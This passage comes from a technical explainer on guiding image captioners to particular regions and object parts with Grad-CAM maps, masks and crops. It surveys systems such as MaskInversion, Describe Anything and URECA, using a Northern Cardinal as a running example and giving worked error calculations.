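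The user can also choose the region. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* uses Grad-CAM to find what BLIP's captions leave out, and its system lets the user multiply the vectors of selected patches by a weight before the captioner generates text. In one photograph, raising the weight of the sunglasses from 1 to 5 added "dark glasses" to the caption. In another, setting it to 0 replaced "sunglasses" with "black shirt".

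Finding the right weight takes trial and error. Most examples needed a value between 2 and 10, but one needed 60. Too high a weight makes the caption repeat words or lose its meaning. The method also works only if the captioner can recognise the feature.

Changing the caption's opening words was often enough to steer the captioner. The researchers took 214 images of fish whose segments looked like hats and replaced "a picture of" with "the person is wearing". The new captions mentioned a hat, beanie or hoodie in 193 of them. Nine of the 21 failures had no hat in the photograph, which suggests that the captioner was not simply adding one regardless of the image. But small differences in wording could change the result. For one photograph, "the man is wearing" produced "headphones", and "the person is wearing" did not.

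### Cropping in current models

Plug-and-Play VQA needed captions because its language model could not take images. Multimodal language models process image patches directly, so newer systems usually select a region and give the model an enlarged crop of it. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) is the closest of these to the older pipelines. One version of its method multiplies the attention linking the answer to the image by the positive part of its gradients, then crops the photograph around the area with the highest values. The paper argues that these models fail on small details mainly because they perceive them poorly, even though their attention is usually on the right region. If so, a map from inside the model can be good enough for choosing the crop even when the model's first answer is wrong.

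More recent models can request crops themselves. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests whether this helps with questions about small details in crowded scenes, and includes a version of the random-region test. Without tools, GPT-5.4 answered 14.33 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.33 percent. With random crops, they reached 23.67 and 25.67 percent, and they did better still with crops they requested. Some random crops contain the target by luck, which may explain part of their benefit. Blurring or blacking out the requested crops removed much of the gain, so the models did use the details in them.

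The gain is smaller on broader tasks. In *AgentVista* (2026), a test of agents on difficult realistic images, visual tools alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18.18 to 20.10 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 13.40 to 17.22 percent. Cropping was the most common operation. Web search without visual tools helped Gemini 3 Pro more, raising its score to 26.32 percent.

Researchers disagree about why a crop helps. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the gain to removing the background, since hiding the background at the same resolution raised accuracy and enlarging the whole image did not. Other work it cites found that enlarging the whole image, without adding detail, changed many answers, and attributed this to how the model cuts the image into patches. In Plug-and-Play VQA, the sampled patches improved the answers even though they have no more pixels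 than the original image, so leaving out irrelevant regions can help without extra detail.

*LookWise* (2026) reports that forced cropping of simple images adds computation and can mislead a model into a wrong answer. It treats a crop as useful only if the model's confidence is higher after the crop than before. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), the model decides whether to zoom before it starts reasoning. It is instructed not to zoom when the question concerns the whole scene or the relevant object is already clear. For example, a crop would usually be justified for a beak a few pixels wide, but not for a question about the weather.

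Captioning a chosen region no longer requires a heatmap or a crop. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) presents a method that can caption any area, from a single patch to the whole image, without training on labelled regions. Other captioners accept a mask directly.

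## Describing an object part from its mask

If a captioner accepts a mask, a Grad-CAM map can in principle tell it which part to describe. Take a photograph of a male Northern Cardinal, a red songbird with a pointed crest, a black face and a thick orange-red beak. A program could caption its parts in five steps:

1. Give an image-text matching model such as BLIP the phrase "the bird's beak", and compute the Grad-CAM map of the matching score.
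2. Cut the map at a threshold to get a mask.
3. Show the masked region to a captioner, which might write "a short, thick, orange-red beak".
4. Repeat the first three steps with "wing" and "belly".
5. Have a language model merge the phrases into one caption.

### Where the chain breaks

Step 1 produces a map even if the object lacks the part. Unless the program checks the map's highest value before rescaling, the captioner may describe webbed feet on a bird that has none.

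Step 2 is probably the weakest. On PartImageNet, even the best CLIP maps gave a correct box for only about 16 percent of parts. A beak may also fill less than one cell of the map's grid, so its mask will usually include some of the face. If the face is black, the captioner might then write "a black beak" even when the beak is another color.

The masks for "wing" and "belly" can overlap, in which case step 4 describes the same feathers under both names. In step 5 the language model receives only the phrases. It may identify the bird as a cardinal from them and add a crest to the description, even though none of the masks covers one.

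Masking and captioning errors compound. If, for example, 40 percent of the masks are usable and the captioner describes 80 percent of the well-masked parts correctly, each part is described correctly 32 percent of the time. All three parts are then correct in 0.32³, or about 3 percent, of photographs. The true figure would be somewhat higher because real errors are not independent, since a large, clear bird makes every part easier.

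A wrong mask can also produce a correct caption. If the mask for a cardinal's wing falls on its belly, the caption "red feathers" is still true of the wing. Comparing the caption with a human one would miss this error, so a test also has to check the mask.

Researchers have tested this chain only in pieces. The gScoreCAM tests on parts end with a box. Plug-and-Play VQA goes from a map to captions, but it is scored on question answering and uses a random sample of patches instead of a mask. Captioners built for masks start from regions that people or segmentation models have outlined.

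### Ways to show a region

The program can crop the photograph around the mask, which enlarges the part but removes its surroundings, or leave it uncropped and blank out everything outside the mask. Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *Describe Anything* that with either method the model may fail to recognise the object or refuse to caption it. Drawing an outline or a circle around the part keeps the surroundings, but the line can disappear against a busy background, especially around something small, and it makes the photograph unlike those the model learned from.

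The mask can also enter the model as a separate input, which leaves the photograph unchanged. In Lian and colleagues' model, a small layer turns the part of the mask under each patch into a vector and adds it to the patch's own vector:

$$x = E_I(I) + E_M(M) + P$$

Here $E_I(I)$ encodes the image, $E_M(M)$ the mask and $P$ the position. The mask layer outputs zeros at the start of training, so the model initially behaves as it did before and gradually learns to use the mask.

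In *MaskInversion*, Bousselham, Chaybouti and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods on CLIP. They gave CLIP a true object mask and measured how often it picked the right class name from 19 classes in PASCAL VOC and 350 in a subset of OpenImages.

| How CLIP received the region | PASCAL VOC (%) | OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph, no region marked | 40.1 | 28.9 |
| Crop | 27.9 | 0.8 |
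| Everything outside the mask blanked out | 75.0 | 33.8 |
| Everything outside the mask blurred | 71.8 | 39.4 |
| Red circle around the region | 47.5 | 40.5 |
| Mask as extra input (AlphaCLIP) | 52.6 | 43.0 |

AlphaCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained on millions of masked regions. Blanking out the background worked best on VOC but was among the weaker methods on OpenImages, so no method is best on both collections. Cropping did worse than using the whole photograph on both. The 0.8 percent score is so close to chance that lost context alone may not explain it.

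The area next to a region seems to be the most useful context for captioning it. Lian and colleagues tested their captioner on prepared questions about details that a description should or should not contain. A language model judged the answers, and the final score is the average of the scores on the two kinds of question.

| What the captioner received | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 48.7 |
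| Tight crop | 60.1 |
| Whole photograph and tight crop, placed one after the other | 42.4 |
| Whole photograph and tight crop, linked by cross-attention | 63.2 |
| Wider crop | 65.4 |
| Whole photograph and wider crop, linked by cross-attention | 67.3 |

The wider crop enlarges the region's box, for example to three times its width and height, and is at least 48 pixels on each side. A beak 20 pixels wide and 12 high would get a crop of 60 by 48 pixels, which includes much of the cardinal's face. This crop alone scored 5.3 points higher than the tight one, and linking it to the whole photograph added only 1.9 points.

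Precise masks also work better than rougher markings. In *FINECAPTION* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024), replacing the captioner's masks with boxes lowered CIDEr from 127.95 to 96.85, and replacing them with outlines drawn on the image lowered it to 95.97. The boxes had an average IoU of only 0.56 with the masks. Grad-CAM masks of parts often overlap the true part less than that, so a captioner that receives them may lose much of the advantage of using a mask.

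### Why a part is hard to name without its object

Without the rest of the image, a small orange cone could be a beak, a carrot or a traffic cone, and a patch of red feathers could come from almost anywhere on a cardinal. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a vision-language model relies on this context to identify a part. The study tested LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, on 2,840 part regions in 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal. The 394 bird regions included beaks, wings, tails and feet.

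They did not ask the model for a caption. At each patch of a part, they turned the model's internal vector into a probability for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, and found the rank of the correct part name. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, the score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

and the best patch counts for the whole part. First place scores 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000, tenth place scores 0.78 and hundredth place 0.56. For bird parts, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA averaged 0.90, which corresponds to about third place.

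Takishita and colleagues then blocked the part's patches from exchanging information with the rest of the image, but not with each other.

| Where they blocked the exchange | Effect on identifying parts |
|---|---|
| Language model only | Slightly worse |
| CLIP's image encoder only | Worse, but much closer to the original than to the full block |
| Both | Large drop |

The surroundings therefore matter a great deal, but the model can use them in either CLIP or the language model. The language model mainly reads the result if CLIP has already mixed the surroundings into the patch vectors, and can supply most of the missing context itself if CLIP has not. However, it could not fully make up for the damage from blocking CLIP's early layers. Some parts are recognisable on their own, and results for a person's leg got only a little worse even under the full block.

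The probe's results don't directly measure caption errors on cropped photographs, because the probe reads internal vectors and the blocked model still has each patch's position in the image. But they explain why a crop that includes the bird's face is likely to work better than one that contains only the beak.

CLIP identified the parts much less well than LLaVA, even when Takishita and colleagues restricted its final layers to the part's patches. They think the weakness is mainly in CLIP's text encoder, because LLaVA gets the part information from the same image encoder. In step 1 of the chain, a CLIP map for "beak" relies on the text encoder, so it may be poor even though the image vectors contain information about the beak.

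### MaskInversion

Bousselham and colleagues' own method leaves the photograph and the model unchanged, and adjusts only the vector that represents the image. CLIP's class vector lies in the same space as its text vectors, so comparing it with phrases gives a label, and some captioners take it as their only input. MaskInversion makes a version of the vector for one region:

1. Run CLIP once and copy the class vector.
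2. Compute the similarity between the copy and the average of the photograph's patch vectors, and use its gradients to make an explanation map.
3. Measure how far the map is from the mask.
4. Adjust the copy so that its map fits the mask better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten adjustments.

The mismatch in step 3 is a version of the Dice score that works with graded values. For a map $E$ and a mask $m$,

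$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i E_i m_i}{\sum_i E_i + \sum_i m_i}$$

Suppose the mask covers the first two of four patches and the map's values are 1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0. The overlap is 1.3, the map adds up to 1.9 and the mask to 2, so the loss is 1 − 2.6/3.9 = 0.33. If an adjustment changes the map to 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the loss falls to 1 − 3.6/3.9 = 0.08.

An optional second term preserves context by keeping the vector close to the original class vector. Bousselham and colleagues used it for phrases that refer to an object's surroundings and left it out for plain class names. They also rearranged the computation so that the slow gradient step runs only once per photograph, which cut the time for 100 masks from 1.27 to 0.44 seconds.

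The MaskInversion paper tested captions by giving the adjusted vector to CLIPCap, a captioner trained on CLIP's ordinary class vectors. A caption counted as correct if CLIP's text encoder placed it closer to the human description of the masked region than to the descriptions of other regions in the photograph. Accuracy was 20.1 percent with the ordinary class vector, 31.8 percent with AlphaCLIP and 48.4 percent with MaskInversion. A caption can pass this test with wrong details, because it only has to match its own region's description better than the others.

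One of two ways to use Grad-CAM in this method would be to supply the mask. Mild errors in the mask did little harm. On COCO, the right class name ranked first for 44.7 percent of true masks, 44.3 percent of slightly enlarged masks and 42.7 percent of slightly shrunken ones. A part mask on the wrong patch is a much larger error, and the method would fit the vector to that patch just as closely.

Grad-CAM can also make the explanation map in step 2, but it performed badly there. On PASCAL VOC, accuracy was 34.6 percent with Grad-CAM, 47.6 percent with Grad-CAM without its ReLU, and 85.4 percent with LeGrad, a method designed for vision transformers. The ReLU helps when researchers cut boxes from a finished map, but it lowers accuracy when they use the map as a training signal, likely because the cells it sets to zero give the adjustment no direction in which to improve.

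### Captioners built for masks

Hua and colleagues trained their captioner, FineCaption, on descriptions written by people. SAM outlined 14,590 people and objects in 5,392 photographs, and annotators wrote 186,490 descriptions of separate attributes such as colour, material, hair, pose and position relative to other objects. The model takes the mask and a small version of the photograph, and adds detail from two encoders that work at 1024 by 1024 pixels. GPT-4 judged that FineCaption described the requested attribute correctly 56.84 percent of the time, compared with 50.26 percent for the best competitor trained on the same data. Describing one attribute of one region is close to what step 3 requires, but these regions are mostly whole people and objects.

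Lian and colleagues' Describe Anything Model needed far more data, about 1.4 million regions. They began with masks that people had drawn and labelled with the names of objects and parts, and had a vision-language model expand each label into a detailed description. They then trained their captioner to write the description from the image and mask alone. Next, they used it to caption regions in unlabelled photographs, and added the captions that CLIP matched well to the training data. The model's score on the prepared questions rose from 53.3 percent with one source collection to 63.8 percent with several, and to 67.3 percent with the extra photographs.

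They also tested parts separately. In PACO, a collection of everyday objects with outlined parts, a model has to name a region and decide whether it is a whole object or a part. The score, semantic IoU, is the number of words shared by the answer and the true label, divided by the number of distinct words in the two. "Beak" for "bird beak" would score 0.5. The Describe Anything Model scored 73.2 percent, compared with 52.7 for Osprey and 50.0 for VP-LLaVA, two earlier captioners for marked regions. This is the best evidence that step 3 can work for parts. However, people made the masks, and a model that names a part correctly may still get its colour or shape wrong. On questions about details that should appear in a description, the Describe Anything Model scored only 52.3 percent.

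On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.5 percent overall and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.8, against 67.3 for the Describe Anything Model. Those two general models are more than a year old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *URECA*, trained a captioner to describe a region so that nobody would confuse it with a similar one nearby. Their masks come from SA-1B, the collection behind SAM, and they arranged the masks of each photograph in a tree, with a bird above its head and the head above its beak. A vision-language model wrote the training captions in three passes:

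- Working down the tree, it wrote a short phrase for each region. It saw the region with its surroundings blurred, the larger region with the part outlined, and the larger region's caption.
- Working back up, it wrote a fuller caption for each region from the captions of its parts and an image with the region outlined.
- For regions that looked alike, it rewrote the captions to bring out the differences.

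The second pass is a tested version of step 5. The model receives a warning that the part descriptions may be wrong or redundant, along with instructions to leave out anything that contradicts the image. A language model that merges phrases without seeing the image can't check for such contradictions.

On Lim and colleagues' test set, an ordinary multimodal model scored 27.7 on METEOR, which compares a caption's words with a reference and allows for synonyms. Cropping the region lowered the score to 26.5, and outlining it lowered the score to 25.5. Lim and colleagues' trained captioner, which turns the mask into extra tokens, scored 41.3. ViP-LLaVA, which takes marks drawn on the photograph as input, scored 37.7 after training on the same data, so most of the gain probably comes from the training captions and only a few points from the mask input. The score covers objects, parts and background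 together, and models generated the reference captions. Lim and colleagues also note that METEOR gives a distinguishing word no more weight than any other.

### Building a caption out of parts

Feinglass and Yang add part details to a caption written by another model. Their program finds the nouns in the caption, matches each to a box from an object detector and looks for smaller boxes inside it. It ranks these parts by how much of each lies inside the object's box and by the detector's confidence. The detector supplies the part's name and an attribute such as its colour, which the program adds after the noun, as in "a bird with a black beak".

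They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with captions from a model called Oscar. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention.

| Caption | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.63 | 15.52 | 6.40 |
| With 1 part | 50.16 | 21.36 | 10.52 |
| With up to 5 parts | 11.00 | 25.47 | 17.39 |
| With up to 10 parts | 4.06 | 24.78 | 19.44 |

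Adding one part to the caption improved every score. Adding five made the captions match more of what people had written, but CIDEr fell far below its starting value. CIDEr is sensitive to length and repetition, so a long list of parts can lower it even if every detail is true. But some details were false or redundant, and the scores don't separate the effect of those details from the effect of length. A program that merges phrases for beak, wing and belly would also have to choose how many to keep.

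Waheed and An (2025), in *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, use SAM to select the regions. Their system, HBoP, uses up to five of the largest segments for general captions, groups of segments for regional captions and the remaining small segments for fine detail. BLIP captions the patches of each region separately. HBoP's captions for a photograph repeated each other much less than BLIP's usual captions did and were nearly as varied as human captions.

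Waheed and An also compared HBoP with Plug-and-Play VQA, which samples image patches using a Grad-CAM map. A language model rated how meaningful the captions were, giving HBoP 8.56, Plug-and-Play VQA 7.70 and human captions 9.17. Waheed and An attribute Plug-and-Play VQA's lower score to the Grad-CAM sampling. But Plug-and-Play VQA samples scattered patches to answer a question, so a connected Grad-CAM mask might do better. BLIP's captions of the whole photograph scored 9.36, which suggests that the rating favours ordinary scene descriptions.

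*PartConcepts* adds captions of cropped parts to an image generator's training prompts so that the generator learns to put a colour on the right part. The generator did this less reliably without the captions. The paper doesn't score the captions themselves.

Its part masks are more relevant to the chain. The model, trained on outlines that people drew, can also outline a part from a phrase such as "left wing". It reached an IoU of 77 percent for birds' torsos, 67 for heads and 53 for tails, but only 38 for beaks, 24 for each wing and 18 for the left leg. The benchmark counts the left and right wings separately, so confusing them lowers the score. Grad-CAM has no training on outlines, so it is unlikely to mask beaks or legs better than this.

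The systems differ in where their regions come from, and in how easily a Grad-CAM map could take over.

| System | Source of the region | Could a Grad-CAM map supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| MaskInversion | Any mask the user provides | Yes, but the method fits a wrong mask as readily as a right one |
| FineCaption | SAM masks | Yes, though the masks would be rougher than those in training |
| Describe Anything Model | Masks, or clicks and boxes that SAM turns into masks | Yes, and the map's brightest point could serve as a click, although SAM may then outline the whole bird |
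| URECA | SAM masks arranged in a tree | Yes for a single region, but not for the tree |
| TROPE, Feinglass and Yang's method | Detector boxes with names and attributes | Only the location, because the map needs the part's name beforehand and gives no colour |
| HBoP | SAM segments | Only for parts that somebody names first |
| PartConcepts | Crops around parts that people outlined | Yes, but mask errors would end up in the training captions |

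### From a highlighted region to a reason

Part captions can also explain a classifier. *VALE*, a framework from 2024, uses SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, to find the regions that contributed most to a label. SAM then cuts out the object in those regions, and a vision-language model describes it. The same design works with a Grad-CAM map in place of SHAP.

The description depends only on the photograph and the mask. Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "Northern Cardinal", and their maps give the same mask over the crest, but one relied on the crest's shape and the other on its colour. The captioner receives the same input for both, so apart from random variation in wording it writes the same explanation, perhaps "a pointed red crest". That phrase describes the region correctly but doesn't show which property each classifier used.

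Covering the crest doesn't settle the question either, because it removes the shape and the colour together. A better test changes one property at a time. Suppose that the class score responds as follows:

| Change to the photograph | Class score |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Crest covered | 7 |
| Crest repainted grey, same shape | 11.5 |
| Crest flattened, same red | 7.5 |

Covering the crest lowers the score by 5, so the region matters. Repainting the crest lowers the score by 0.5 and flattening it lowers the score by 4.5, so the network relied mainly on the shape. The caption "The model decided because of the red crest" would therefore mislead readers, who might expect the network to fail on female cardinals, which are mostly brown but have a crest of the same shape. To rule out that the editing itself lowered the score, the researcher should make equally large edits somewhere unimportant,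 such as the branch.

The answer can also depend on the rival class, as with the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala. For example, the crest's shape may not distinguish the cardinal from the Pyrrhuloxia, a mostly grey relative with a similar crest.

If the map is inaccurate, the text may describe the wrong region. The best mean Dice score in Nguezet and colleagues' study was 0.384. If a mask with that score were the same size as the tumour, about 38 percent of its pixels would lie inside the tumour, so text about the texture inside the mask would mostly describe tissue outside the tumour.

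Names for channels, such as the books and shelves that Selvaraju and colleagues found for "book store", come closer to explaining the classifier's decision because they depend on its own channels and weights. In a network with the final layers CAM requires, each channel's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its average value. If a "crest" channel has a weight of 2 and an average of 1.5, it adds 3 points, and a "red" channel with a weight of 0.3 and an average of 4 adds 1.2.

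*TextCAM* (2025) extends this to free text. It uses CLIP and linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for separating groups, to describe what each channel responds to, then combines the descriptions using the CAM weights. The text therefore changes if the classifier's weights change.

The channel names are still approximate. A channel named "crest" may respond to any pointed outline against the sky, including a leaf. The name would then be misleading, even though the channel's contribution of 3 points would be correct. The edited photographs would reveal such a mistake, because replacing the crest with a pointed leaf would hardly change the score. CLIP also has difficulty naming parts, which could add errors when the evidence is a beak or a wing.
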